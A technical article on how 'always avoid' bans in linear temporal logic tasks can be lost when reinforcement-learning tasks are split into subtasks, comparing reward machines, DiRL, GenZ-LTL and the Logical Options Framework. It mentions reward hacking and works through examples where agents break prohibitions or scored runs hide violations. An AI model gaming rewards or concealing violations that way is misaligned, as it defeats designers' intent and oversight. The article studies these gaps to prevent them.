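# Whether "always avoid" requirements survive when temporal-logic tasks are split into subtasks for reinforcement learning

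## Tasks in temporal logic, automata and the three ways to lose a prohibition

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. Somebody has to write the reward, which is laborious for a task with several stages. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) explains that the user usually composes rewards for the stages by hand, and that a poor choice can lead to reward hacking, in which the agent collects reward without achieving the goal. This has led to interest in stating the task in a formal language and deriving the reward from that statement. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Pnueli introduced in 1977 and which computer scientists first used to verify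 reactive systems, has become a common choice of language.

LTL tasks often combine goals with prohibitions. For example, a delivery robot should fetch a parcel and bring it to the right room without ever knocking anything over. Many learning methods split such a task into subtasks and train either a separate policy for each or one policy that takes the current subtask as an input. The goals are easy to split because they come one after another, but the prohibition applies at every step. Whether it remains in force within each subtask depends on how the method splits the task.

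### Environments and labels

Reinforcement learning usually models the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a function p(s′ | s, a) giving the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, which makes later rewards count less than earlier ones. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A policy assigns each state a probability distribution over actions. Learning is the search for a policy with the highest expected return, where the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ….

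The running example is the office gridworld from *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020). The agent moves one cell at a time in the four compass directions. It picks up coffee on some cells and mail on another, and hands over whatever it is carrying when it reaches the office. Some cells hold decorations, which break if the agent steps on them.

To the learner these are only coordinates, but the task concerns coffee and decorations, so the designer chooses a set P of propositions, statements that are true or false at each moment. Three are enough here: c (the agent is at a coffee station), o (it is at the office) and d (it is on a decoration). A labelling function L: S → 2^P maps each state to the set of propositions that are true there, where 2^P is the set of all subsets of P. L returns the empty set for an empty stretch of corridor and {d} for a decoration cell. As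 the agent moves, it produces a sequence of these sets, called a trace, and an LTL formula is true or false of a trace.

A ban on d covers only what the labelling function L marks as d, so a vase that L overlooks is unprotected. Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate (2026) re-implemented six current methods for learning from LTL in *Jaxolotl* and noted that all six assume an accurate labelling function with access to privileged information about the state.

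### The formula

LTL combines propositions with the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∨ (or), and adds operators over time:

- F φ, "eventually φ". F c is true if the agent reaches coffee now or at some later step.
- G φ, "always φ". G ¬d is true if the agent is off the decorations now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ, "φ until ψ". ¬d U c is true if the agent does reach coffee and touches no decoration before it gets there.

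A fourth operator, X φ, means that φ holds at the next step. Of the four, X and U are the basic ones. *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) defines φ U ψ as holding at step i if ψ holds at some step j ≥ i and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including j. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) derives the other two from U, with F φ short for "true U φ" and G φ short for ¬F¬φ. "Always not d" therefore means "not eventually d".

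The coffee task is F(c ∧ F o) ∧ G ¬d. The left half requires the agent to reach coffee at some point and to reach the office at that moment or later. The right half, G ¬d, is the avoidance clause. *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) writes the same task with an extra X, as F(c ∧ X F o) ∧ G ¬d, which requires the office visit to come strictly later than the coffee. The two versions agree unless a coffee station and the office share a cell.

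A finite run can prove F(c ∧ F o) true but never false. Once the agent has delivered the coffee, the formula holds whatever happens afterwards, and until then the agent might still deliver it. G ¬d is a safety formula, which a finite run can only prove false. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a safety formula as one where every violating trace contains a bad prefix, a finite opening stretch that no continuation can repair. For G ¬d, any finite run that includes a step on a decoration is a bad prefix. A run without such a step doesn't prove the formula true, because on an infinite trace the agent could always break something later.

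Learning happens in finite episodes, so methods have to do something about this. One remedy is to change the logic. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) works with LTL over finite traces, on the ground that its episodes stop at a fixed horizon, and there G ranges only over the steps that remain in the episode. The other is to change the formula. Toro Icarte and colleagues, in their 2018 paper, kept to formulas that a finite run can confirm, which rules out "always not q" on its own but admits "not q until p". When they wanted a rule to hold throughout a task they attached it to every goal with an until, up to and including the step at which the agent achieves the goal. Applied to the office, this gives

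¬d U (c ∧ ¬d ∧ (¬d U (o ∧ ¬d))).

The rewriting turns the single clause G ¬d into two copies, one for the way to the coffee and one for the way to the office, and deleting either copy leaves that part of the route unprotected. The formula also determines how long a ban lasts. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) includes among its test tasks an endless patrol between two goals with a permanent ban on one region, and a two-goal task whose safety constraint ends partway through. A method that splits tasks has to handle both correctly, and copying every ban into every subtask would be wrong for the second.

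### The automaton and the reward machine

An agent that sees only its current cell cannot tell whether it has already fetched the coffee, but a finite-state machine can record this. Any formula of LTL over finite traces has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton, a fact that *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) relies on. For tasks that run forever, the usual counterpart is a Büchi automaton, in which a run succeeds if it visits an accepting state infinitely often. At each step, the task automaton reads one set of labels and updates its state.

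The automaton for the coffee task has four states: start, "has coffee", "done" and failure. In the start state the agent has no coffee. A label with c and without d moves the automaton to "has coffee", while a label with neither leaves it where it is, so passing the office empty-handed changes nothing. From "has coffee", a label with o and without d leads to "done", while an empty corridor or a second coffee changes nothing. From both the start state and "has coffee", any label with d leads to the failure state, which has no way out. Nangue Tasse and colleagues describe it as a sink from which the agent can never solve the task. Strictly, G ¬d on an infinite trace would also need an arrow from "done" to failure, in case the agent delivers the coffee and then steps on a decoration. The usual construction drops that arrow and ends the episode at delivery.

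A reward machine is a task automaton that also outputs rewards. Toro Icarte and colleagues define it as having a set of machine states U, an initial state u₀, a set of terminal states, a transition function that maps the current machine state and label set to the next machine state, and a reward function. In the simple kind, the reward is a number that depends on the machine state and the label set. For the coffee task, the reward is 1 on the move from "has coffee" to "done" and 0 on every other move, including the move to failure, which ends the episode.

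The learner then works on the product of environment and machine, where each state is a pair ⟨s, u⟩ of the agent's cell s and the machine's state u. If the state were only the cell, the reward would depend on history, since the reward for the same step into the office is 1 with coffee and 0 without. The machine's state records the relevant history, so any standard algorithm applies to the product. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that a policy for the product has the same expected return as it does in the original problem. The product also keeps the whole specification, both the goals and the prohibition. Every pair with u = failure has no value, so the learner can in principle learn to avoid these pairs, though it may still do so badly.

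### Cutting the task into subtasks

A subtask moves the task automaton from one state to a chosen next state. The coffee task has two subtasks, moving from the start state to "has coffee" and moving from "has coffee" to "done".

A learned subtask is usually represented as an option, a policy that a higher level can use as a single step. An option consists of the set of states in which it may start, the policy that chooses actions while it runs, and a rule giving the probability that it stops in each state. Toro Icarte and colleagues train one option for each arrow of the reward machine, with a bonus for causing the intended transition. A machine that asks for both coffee and mail, in either order, has five arrows between different states and four that loop back, so it has nine options. Each may start in any cell, provided the machine is in the state where its arrow begins, and stops as soon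 as the machine state changes. The higher level learns which option to launch. In their experiments, they left out the options for the loops and those for reaching a bad terminal state by breaking a decoration. Leaving out the options for breaking decorations does not by itself teach the remaining options to avoid decorations.

Tasks can also be split in other ways. One of the baselines in the 2018 paper by Toro Icarte and colleagues has an option for each proposition, which stops when that proposition becomes true. "Go to the office" is then the same skill whatever the formula, and it doesn't include avoiding decorations. This is a reach-only subtask, which has a goal but nothing to avoid on the way. A reach-avoid subtask also has a set of things to avoid until the agent reaches the goal.

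*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) shows how to read both parts off the automaton. The method traces every path from the current automaton state to acceptance. A label to reach is one that moves the automaton a step along such a path, and a label to avoid is one that moves it to a different state on none of these paths. The propositions c, o and d give eight possible labels. In the start state of the coffee automaton, {c} is a label to reach, and the four labels containing d must be avoided because each leads to failure. The empty label and {o} are in neither group because they leave the state unchanged. After the coffee, the label to reach becomes {o} and the same four remain forbidden.

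A formula can also be split at its "and". *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits F goal ∧ G ¬collision into two subtasks, "always avoid collisions" and "eventually reach the goal". Unlike coffee and office, these cannot run one after the other, because avoiding collisions never finishes and must continue the whole time the agent is trying to reach the goal. A method that splits a formula this way needs some way to make both subtasks act on the same behaviour at the same time.

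Tasks are split mostly because the reward for a whole task is so rare. Under the reward machine above, an untrained agent gets no reward until it happens to fetch coffee, miss every decoration and enter the office, all in one episode. In an extreme case, Toro Icarte and colleagues trained a simulated running robot to shuttle between two points, with one reward per lap. A standard deep learning algorithm on the product was no better than random after 30 million steps, which took more than three days of computation. Their option-based learner, which split the task, completed about six laps per episode. A variant that kept the task whole, but reused each experience as if the machine had been in every one of its states, completed nine.

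The other reason is that skills can be reused. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained eleven basic skills for the office once, for 100,000 steps, then combined them without further training to solve four sets of tasks with near-optimal performance. The methods they compared against had 400,000 training steps for each set. If an agent must accept new instructions every day, there is good reason to reuse skills instead of training a new policy for each formula.

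Splitting a task into subtasks is usually said to make the agent short-sighted. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that their option for fetching coffee heads for the nearest coffee station, where it gets its bonus soonest, even when another station is on a better route to the office. Abate and colleagues describe a warehouse robot with the task "approach shelf, then pick up hammer". If it considers only the first part, it can't know which shelf to approach. The literature mostly treats this as a loss of speed or success. Violating a prohibition is a different kind of failure, because an agent that takes a longer route can still complete the task correctly, even though it is slower, but one that breaks a decoration can't.

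### Three questions about a split task

A prohibition can be lost when a subtask omits the "always avoid" clause. In the coffee task, an option that learns only "reach a coffee station" will take the shortest route there, even if it crosses a decoration. The task automaton moves to failure only after the decoration is broken, and the policy that chose the step had no information that the cell was forbidden. On a map where the shortest route has no decorations, the same option looks safe, so a good record on a few maps is weak evidence that the subtask contains the clause.

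Even when a subtask keeps the prohibition, the reward may not enforce it. Suppose the subtask is "reach c, avoid d", and training pays 1 for reaching the coffee and 0 for breaking a decoration, ending the attempt in both cases. Let the discount factor be 0.9, and let the floor be slippery near the decorations. A safe route around them takes 30 steps and has a return of 0.9²⁹, about 0.05. A short cut between them takes 10 steps and ends in a breakage half the time, so its expected return is 0.5 × 0.9⁹, about 0.19, which is more than four times as high. A learner that maximises return will therefore take the short cut and break a decoration in about half its runs, even though the subtask names d and the automaton has a failure state.

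A subtask can obey a prohibition and still end in a state from which the next subtask cannot be completed without breaking it. The environment state in which one subtask ends and the next begins is the handover state. Suppose one coffee station is in a side room whose door locks behind the agent and whose only other exit is blocked by a row of decorations, while a second station is further away in the open corridor. An option that has always satisfied "reach c, avoid d", where c is coffee and d is decorations, goes to the nearer station and gets coffee without touching anything. The office option then starts in a room from which no sequence of actions reaches the office without d. Even if this option contains the same clause and its training severely punished every violation, it can only cross the decorations and break the prohibition, or stay in the room and leave the coffee undelivered.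 A success rate that counts only completed deliveries would record both outcomes as the same failure.

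## Writing the prohibition into every subtask

The direct way to keep a ban in force after a task is split is to copy it into every subtask, and two methods do this automatically. DiRL, from Jothimurugan and colleagues, derives the copies from the grammar of the specification, while GenZ-LTL, from Guo and colleagues, derives them from the task automaton. On the coffee task, both apply ¬d on the way to the coffee and again on the way to the office. They differ when a ban covers only part of the task, and each can drop a ban without warning if the designer makes a small mistake in writing or translating the formula.

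### SPECTRL and the abstract graph

Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, designed SPECTRL, the language in which DiRL takes its tasks. Its basic unit is the predicate, a function that returns true or false for an environment state. The user can supply any such function and can join predicates with "and" and "or". SPECTRL has no "not", so "off the decorations" is a predicate that the user has to write, just like "at a coffee station". Here c, o and ¬d stand for these predicates. A specification φ takes one of four forms:

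- *achieve b*: the run reaches a state where b is true.
- *φ₁ ensuring b*: the run satisfies φ₁, and b is true in every state of the run.
- *φ₁; φ₂*: the run splits at some step into a first part that satisfies φ₁ and a second part that satisfies φ₂.
- *φ₁ or φ₂*: the run satisfies at least one of the two.

"Achieve" and "ensuring" correspond to F and G. The 2020 paper's example is a robot that must reach q and then p, avoid an obstacle O and never run out of fuel. In SPECTRL, this is achieve (reach q; reach p) ensuring (avoid O ∧ fuel > 0). The coffee task has the same form: (achieve c; achieve o) ensuring ¬d.

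DiRL converts the specification into an abstract graph, a directed graph without cycles. Each vertex represents a region of the state space, and each edge represents the subtask of getting from one region to the next. Each edge e has a set Safe(e) of permitted trajectories. A run satisfies the graph if it visits, in order, the regions along some path from the initial vertex to a final one, and each stretch between consecutive visits belongs to Safe(e) for the edge e connecting those regions.

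DiRL builds the graph by following the grammar. For *achieve b* it makes two vertices, one for the whole state space and one for the states where b is true, and joins them with an edge on which every trajectory is safe. For *φ₁; φ₂* it draws edges from the final vertices of the first graph to the vertices directly after the second graph's initial vertex. For *φ₁ or φ₂* it merges the initial vertices of the two graphs.

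For *φ₁ ensuring b*, DiRL keeps the vertices and edges of the graph for φ₁ and replaces Safe(e) with Safe(e) ∩ Stay(b) on every edge, where Stay(b) is the set of trajectories in which every state satisfies b. It also restricts the region of each vertex after the first to the states that satisfy b, so a coffee station with a decoration on it no longer counts as a goal.

For the coffee task, achieve c gives an edge from the start to the coffee region. Achieve o gives an edge to the office region, and the semicolon chains the two. At this point each edge allows any route. "Ensuring ¬d" then changes both of them:

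- start → coffee: reach a coffee station that has no decoration, by a trajectory in Stay(¬d).
- coffee → office: reach an office cell that has no decoration, by a trajectory in Stay(¬d).

These are the same two copies that Toro Icarte and colleagues would write by hand with their "until" formula. Each visit after the first must come at a later step than the one before, so the office visit has to follow the coffee, as in the version of the LTL formula with an extra X.

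Theorem 3.4 of the DiRL paper guarantees that an infinite run satisfies any SPECTRL specification if and only if it satisfies that specification's graph, so the conversion neither drops prohibitions nor adds new ones. The proof takes the four forms in turn and shows that each construction is correct as long as the graphs for its parts are. The graph has at most one more vertex than the specification has operators. The coffee task has four operators, and its graph has three vertices.

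The theorem applies only to the graph. DiRL still has to train a policy for each edge, and that policy may leave the safe set.

### Reading both sets off the automaton

GenZ-LTL sorts labels by whether they keep the automaton on a path to acceptance. In a Büchi automaton, such a path can always be a lasso, which leads into a cycle containing an accepting state. Guo and colleagues use depth-first search to list every lasso from the current automaton state q. Staying in q counts as progress only if q is accepting. A subgoal is a pair (α⁺, A⁻), where α⁺ is a single label to reach and A⁻ is the set of all labels to avoid.

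For the coffee automaton, this gives the following sets. The label {c, o} occurs only if a coffee station and the office share a cell.

| Automaton state | Labels to reach | Labels to avoid | Labels that change nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | {c}, {c, o} | {d}, {c, d}, {o, d}, {c, o, d} | ∅, {o} |
| Has coffee | {o}, {c, o} | the same four | ∅, {c} |
| Done (infinite trace) | ∅, {c}, {o}, {c, o} | the same four | none |
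| Failure | none | none | all eight |

From the failure state there is no lasso, so the agent has no subgoal left.

The avoid set depends on the automaton state, not on which goal the agent picks. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the labels to reach are {a, b} and {c} and the labels to avoid are {d} and {e}. Both subgoals have the same avoid set, so the agent can switch between them without changing what is off limits. GenZ-LTL relies on this when a goal turns out to be unreachable. If the agent has not reached its label within a time limit, it switches to another label to reach from the same automaton state. Guo and colleagues set the limit from the longest time a subgoal took once training had converged. They call the switch sound because the agent respected the avoid set during the abandoned attempt. One of their test formulas is ¬yellow U ((blue ∧ green) ∨ magenta), on maps where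 no blue region overlaps a green one. An agent that first heads for a blue-green spot has to give up and go to magenta instead, and yellow stays off limits throughout.

*Generalization of Compositional Tasks with Logical Specification via Implicit Planning* (2024) also writes its tasks in SPECTRL but uses a different rule for what to avoid. Each edge in its task graph has a label, and the subtask for an edge is to achieve that label while keeping the labels of all other edges leaving the same vertex false. In its example, this gives "achieve a ensuring (¬b ∧ ¬d)".

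This rule can forbid too much. If the task is to bring either coffee or mail to the office, the two errands correspond to sibling edges. The coffee subtask therefore forbids the mail cell, although the specification doesn't, and the agent can't take a short route through it. Likewise, the mail subtask forbids the coffee stations. The rule can also forbid too little, because it adds ¬d to a subtask only where some sibling edge has d in its label.

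### Bans that cover part of the task

In SPECTRL, the position of "ensuring" relative to the semicolon determines which subtasks the ban covers. In (achieve c; achieve o) ensuring ¬d, it covers both. A user who cares about decorations only while the agent is carrying coffee might instead write achieve c; (achieve o ensuring ¬d). This requires much less than its apparent meaning, "fetch coffee however you like, then go to the office without breaking decorations".

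In a run with the labels ∅, {c}, {d}, {o}, the agent gets coffee, steps on a decoration and then reaches the office. The semicolon requires only that the run can be split at *some* step into two suitable parts. If the split comes after the decoration, the first part is ∅, {c}, {d}, which contains a coffee station, and the second is {o}, which reaches the office and touches no decoration. The run therefore satisfies the specification. Any run that reaches the office after the coffee can be split just before the office in the same way, so the ban only requires the office cell itself to be free of decorations.

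The abstract graph reproduces this. When DiRL joins the graphs of φ₁ and φ₂ with a semicolon, the safe set of the joining edge contains every trajectory that splits into a first piece φ₁ permits after its goal and a second piece φ₂ permits on the way to its own goal. Here φ₁ is achieve c, which permits everything, so a trajectory from the coffee to the office is safe if some final stretch of it, even just the last state, is free of decorations.

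The shaped reward that Jothimurugan and colleagues use in training has the same gap. On a joining edge, as long as the first predicate has held, the safety term penalises only states where *both* predicates are false. The first predicate is trivially true in this example, so the safety term is zero wherever the agent steps. Theorem 3.4 still holds, so the graph has the same meaning as the formula, but the formula doesn't express what the user intended.

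The opposite placement, (achieve c ensuring ¬d); achieve o, behaves as expected. The run must reach a coffee station without touching a decoration, and after that it may touch decorations freely. One of the DiRL test tasks has this form. In a grid of nine rooms, the agent can reach the top-right room through either the top-left or the bottom-right room, and it must avoid an obstacle in the middle-left room only on the leg into the top-left room. So SPECTRL handles a ban that ends partway through a task as expected, but not one that begins partway.

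Bans that begin partway through a task are fairly common. Suppose that once the agent has picked up coffee, it must never enter the server room, s, where a spill would be expensive. In LTL the ban is G(c → G ¬s), which means that whenever c is true, s is false from that step on. If we leave out the decorations, the formula for the errand and this ban together is F(c ∧ X F o) ∧ G(c → G ¬s).

The automaton route handles this automatically. In the start state, {s} and {o, s} change nothing, because an agent without coffee may walk through the server room. The labels to avoid are {c, s} and {c, o, s}, which could occur only if there were a coffee station inside the server room. After the agent gets coffee, it must avoid all four labels that contain s. The avoid set changes when the automaton changes state, so nobody has to decide where to put a bracket.

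The approach also works when a prohibition has to be lifted partway through a task. Guo and colleagues test the formula (F blue) ∧ (¬blue U (green ∧ F yellow)) on a robot that moves among coloured regions. Until the robot reaches green, entering an area that is only blue is a violation. Afterwards, it still has to visit both blue and yellow.

In SPECTRL, achieve c; (achieve o ensuring ¬s) fails for the same reason as before, since the division can come after the visit to the server room. A correct version needs something that forces the division to come early. Let n be the predicate "not at a coffee station", and write

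(achieve n ensuring n); ((achieve c; achieve o) ensuring ¬s).

The first part can't extend past the first coffee, because n is false there. So the second part must begin no later than that coffee, and once it begins, the agent must stay out of the server room. Before then, the agent can go anywhere. This version wrongly rejects only runs that start at a coffee station.

DiRL's shaped reward is now correct too. On the edge that leads to the coffee, it penalises only states where n and ¬s are both false, meaning a coffee station inside the server room. Those are exactly the two labels that GenZ-LTL avoids in the start state. This required an extra predicate and careful handling of the semantics, and nothing in the theorem, the graph or the training reward would have shown a user that the predicate was missing.

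### After the last goal

On an infinite trace, G ¬d requires that d never hold at any step. In the DiRL paper, an infinite run satisfies a specification if some finite prefix of it does. An agent that delivers the coffee at step 40 and first breaks a decoration at step 41 therefore satisfies (achieve c; achieve o) ensuring ¬d, but violates G ¬d.

For finite runs, Jothimurugan and colleagues give each final vertex a set of trajectories that the agent may follow after its last goal, and "ensuring ¬d" narrows that set to Stay(¬d), along with everything else in the construction. For infinite runs, the proof of Theorem 3.4 cuts the run at the moment of delivery. The remainder is then a single state in the final region, which is always acceptable, so the extra set adds no constraint.

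The same formula was stricter in the 2020 method of Jothimurugan and colleagues, which gave every run a fixed number of steps and sought a policy that maximises the probability that the whole run satisfies the specification. A decoration broken after delivery but before the end of the run therefore counted as a violation. Someone who moves a specification unchanged from that method to DiRL loses this protection.

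If the episode ends at delivery, the two meanings are equivalent. If the robot goes straight on to another errand, the specification for that errand has to include the ban again. SPECTRL can't avoid this repetition by describing one endless task, because its graphs have no cycles.

GenZ-LTL can describe endless tasks. One of the test formulas, GF blue ∧ GF green ∧ G ¬(yellow ∨ magenta), requires the robot to keep visiting blue and green and never enter yellow or magenta. The automaton keeps returning to an accepting state, and the same avoid set applies each time. For the coffee task, the "done" row of the table also includes an avoid set for after delivery. But at test time the GenZ-LTL agent chooses and pursues subgoals until the automaton reaches an accepting state, so that row is never used in a task with a final goal.

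### When the translator leaves out the failure state

GenZ-LTL finds a label to avoid by finding an edge that leads off every lasso, but many automata have no such edge. LTL translators are designed mainly to build automata that recognise good runs. No good run enters the failure state, so a translator can remove that state and the edges into it, which makes the automaton smaller without changing which runs it accepts.

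The documentation of Spot's *ltl2tgba*, a command-line tool that translates LTL formulas into automata, describes this kind of clean-up. One step removes "useless strongly connected components", which are groups of states that can all reach one another and that no accepted run needs. A failure state is such a group with one member. The user can restore it with the option --complete, which adds a sink state for rejected traces that would otherwise have no run. According to the documentation, --complete guarantees its result, while --deterministic only expresses a preference.

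A sample in Spot's *Common output options for automata* shows the effect. One state's only edge is a self-loop that requires a certain proposition to be true. No edge covers the case where the proposition is false, and the automaton's listed properties don't include "complete". By contrast, Spot does mark the automaton for F a ∧ GF b as complete. That formula contains no prohibition, so no finite run can violate it.

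Without a failure state, the coffee automaton has these edges:

- Start: on ¬c ∧ ¬d stay, on c ∧ ¬d go to "has coffee".
- Has coffee: on ¬o ∧ ¬d stay, on o ∧ ¬d go to "done".
- Done: on ¬d stay.

The automaton still contains the prohibition and classifies traces correctly. Every edge has ¬d in its condition, so a trace with a decoration in it has no run and is rejected. But no edge has a label containing d, so a program that collects avoid labels from the listed edges finds none. The subgoal in the start state becomes ({c}, ∅), a reach-only subtask, even though the formula includes "always not d".

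If the agent then steps on a decoration, the result depends on the code that tracks the automaton. If the code stops with an error because it finds no matching edge, somebody will notice. If it instead leaves the automaton in its current state, the agent can still deliver the coffee and the run is scored as a success. The missing edge has then removed the ban from the subtask and also kept the violation out of the results.

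Guo and colleagues define the transitions of their automata as a relation, which allows a state to have no edge for some label. The definition of an avoid label therefore works as intended only on a complete automaton. One fix is to have the translator output a complete automaton. Another is to put every label in the avoid set except those that move the automaton along a lasso or leave it in place. Both fixes give the sets in the table. For any formula containing G ¬d, a simple safeguard is to check that no unfinished automaton state has an empty avoid set.

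Translation can also produce a ban that is too strict. Spot prefers small automata by default, and these may be nondeterministic, meaning that one label can lead from a state to several others. For Ga ∨ Gb ∨ Gc, which requires that at least one of three conditions holds forever, the small automaton has four states and the deterministic one has seven. Each run of the small automaton must commit at the start to one condition. If a program picks condition a and reads an avoid set from the resulting state, the agent must keep a true even when it could let a become false and keep b true. This ban causes no violations, but it rules out some legal routes and may lead the agent to treat a feasible task as impossible.

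### One skill for every goal and ban

Once the ban is part of the subtask, "coffee, avoiding decorations" and "coffee, avoiding the server room" are different skills. With five possible goals and four possible hazards, there are 5 reach-only skills and 5 × 2⁴ = 80 reach-avoid skills. DiRL trains a separate policy for each edge it needs, so the amount of training for a single task depends on the size of that task's graph, not on the number of possible skills. But a policy trained with one safe set has no guarantee under another, so adding a ban to an existing task requires retraining the policies for its edges.

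GenZ-LTL trains one policy that takes the subgoal, a pair of α⁺ and A⁻, as an input, so training has to cover every pair the policy might meet. Guo and colleagues take each label in turn as α⁺, discard the remaining labels that conflict with it, and form A⁻ from every combination of the rest. They describe the number of subgoals as exponential in the number of propositions. Before conflicting labels are discarded, the number grows even faster, because A⁻ can be any subset of an exponentially large set of labels. With n propositions there are 2ⁿ labels and up to 2ⁿ × 2^(2ⁿ − 1) pairs, which is 1,024 for three propositions and 524,288 for four. Guo and colleagues train for 15 million steps, which would average about 29 steps per pair with four propositions.

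In real environments, many labels cannot occur. One of the two test environments is a 7 × 7 grid with twelve letters, each of which appears in two places. If no two letters share a cell, a subtask can be to reach any one of the twelve letters while avoiding any subset of the other eleven, which makes 24,576 pairs. That is far fewer than the general bound, but still too many to practise one at a time.

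The input grows as well. The plain encoding of a subgoal uses one bit for each proposition to describe α⁺ and one for each of the 2ⁿ labels to describe A⁻, which makes 20 bits for four propositions and 1,034 for ten. The agent also needs to sense where each label is true. In the second test environment, the robot uses lidar, which measures distances along a fan of beams, and it needs one set of k distances for every label.

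GenZ-LTL handles this with subgoal-induced observation reduction. Once the subgoal is fixed, all that matters about a region is whether it is one to reach, one to avoid or neither, so the policy doesn't need its colour. The policy gets two sets of k distances instead of k × 2ⁿ distances. For each beam, one set gives the distance to the label to reach, and the other gives the distance to the nearest thing to avoid, which is the smallest of the distances to the labels in A⁻. In the letter grid, GenZ-LTL marks each cell as "reach", "avoid" or "neutral". The subgoal needs no separate encoding because the observation already contains it. "Blue, avoiding green" and "yellow, avoiding magenta" become the same problem, so training on one also trains the policy for the other.

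The reduction works only if the robot senses every label in the same way, up to a fixed rearrangement of the readings, such as a lidar mounted back to front. There must also be an operation that merges the readings for several hazards into one without hiding the nearest, as the minimum does for distances. A robot that detects decorations with a camera and wet floors with a moisture sensor can't combine the two readings by taking the smaller number.

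The reduction also makes an incomplete avoid set more dangerous. A policy that receives the full observation at least has the decorations in its input, even when its subgoal doesn't mention them, but the reduction removes any label that is in neither α⁺ nor A⁻. If the translator has left out the failure state and the avoid set is empty, the grid version marks a decoration as "neutral", the same as bare floor, so the policy cannot learn to walk around it.

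## Separating the prohibition from the goals and charging it to all subtasks

DiRL and GenZ-LTL write the ban into each subtask separately. *The Logical Options Framework* (Araki, Li and colleagues, 2021) developed an alternative, known as LOF, that takes the ban out of the task and attaches it to the environment. The designer splits the specification into things that must happen and things that must never happen. The first part becomes an automaton that determines which subgoals to pursue. The second becomes a penalty for breaking the ban, which applies whichever subtask the agent is working on. The justification for this design starts from a theorem about computer programs.

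### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a property as any set of infinite sequences of program states. For a learning task, the sequences are traces of labels, and the property is the set of traces that satisfy the formula. In a safety property, such as G ¬d, every violating trace has a bad prefix, meaning a finite prefix with no continuation in the set. In a liveness property, every finite sequence has some continuation in the set.

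F(c ∧ X F o) is a liveness property because, whatever the agent has done so far, it could still fetch coffee and take it to the office. Liveness is defined over all sequences of labels, including those that walls and locked doors make impossible. Many formulas are neither safety nor liveness properties. For example, ¬d U c combines the safety property "no decoration before the coffee" with the liveness property "coffee eventually".

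Alpern and Schneider prove that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety property is P̄, the smallest one that contains P. It consists of the sequences whose every finite prefix has a continuation in P. The liveness property is L, the set of sequences that are in P or outside P̄. A sequence in both L and P̄ must be in P, so their intersection is P. L is a liveness property because every finite sequence has a continuation in L. If a finite sequence has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L, and if it has none, all its continuations are outside P̄ and therefore in L.

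For the coffee task, P̄ is G ¬d, the intended prohibition. But L is F(c ∧ X F o) ∨ F d, which is true of any run that delivers the coffee or breaks a decoration. A planner that used this L as its goals could finish by walking to the nearest decoration. The designer wants F(c ∧ X F o) instead, which also gives the coffee task when intersected with G ¬d, but the theorem doesn't single it out.

The automaton version has the same feature. *Recognizing safety and liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1987), which LOF cites for the split, starts from a Büchi automaton without failure states. For the safety part, it makes every state accepting, so the automaton rejects a trace only when it has no arrow for the next label. For the liveness part of a deterministic automaton, it sends all the missing arrows to a new accepting state that has no way out. In the coffee automaton, breaking a decoration leads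 to this state, after which every continuation counts as a success.

The theorem also doesn't promise that the two parts use different propositions, and for some tasks no such split exists. Take the errand with the ban on the server room after the coffee, F(c ∧ X F o) ∧ G(c → G ¬s). Two runs that satisfy it, with empty labels from then on, are

- {c}, ∅, {o}
- ∅, {s}, {c}, {o}

Suppose this formula were equivalent to the conjunction of a goal formula about c and o and a ban formula about s. The first run shows that the goal formula accepts coffee at the first step and the office at the third. The second run shows that the ban formula accepts a visit to the server room at the second step. Their conjunction would then accept {c}, {s}, {o}, which the original formula forbids because the agent carries coffee into the server room. So in any correct split of this task, the ban formula has to mention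 coffee.

These definitions concern infinite traces, but Geatti, Pessotto and Tonetta (2025) prove in *Safety and Liveness on Finite Words* that the decomposition also holds for finite runs. On finite runs, a property is a safety property exactly when every prefix of a permitted run is also permitted. G ¬d meets this condition, but some formulas are safety properties only on infinite traces. One example is X p, "p at the next step". A one-step run violates it, but adding a second step where p holds satisfies it.

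### How LOF uses the split

Araki and colleagues assume that the specification is already a liveness formula joined by "and" to a safety formula. They sort the propositions into three groups:

- Subgoals are things the agent must achieve, such as reaching the office. Each is true in exactly one environment state, and in the basic version subgoals appear only in the liveness formula.
- Safety propositions are things to avoid, such as decorations. They appear only in the safety formula and may be true in many states.
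- Event propositions are things the agent doesn't control, such as a phone call that cancels part of the errand. The agent knows their values from the start of the run.

The liveness formula must belong to co-safe LTL, a fragment without "always" whose formulas a finite run can confirm. It translates into a finite automaton, and the agent must be able to reach the goal state from every state of the automaton by achieving subgoals alone. In the experiments, the safety formula is a list of bans of the form G ¬p. LOF adds a penalty for each banned proposition to the environment's ordinary reward. In the delivery gridworld, the agent loses 1 per step and a further 1,000 on an obstacle cell.

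LOF then trains one option for each subgoal, which may start in any state and stops only at that subgoal. Because the safety penalty is part of the environment's reward, each option learns to avoid the banned cells even though its description doesn't include the ban. Training also produces the option's expected total reward from each starting state, which includes the penalties for any violations on the way.

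Finally, LOF uses value iteration to plan over pairs of an automaton state and an environment state, without considering individual steps. For each pair, it repeatedly computes the value of starting each option, which is the option's expected reward plus the value of the pair where the option ends.

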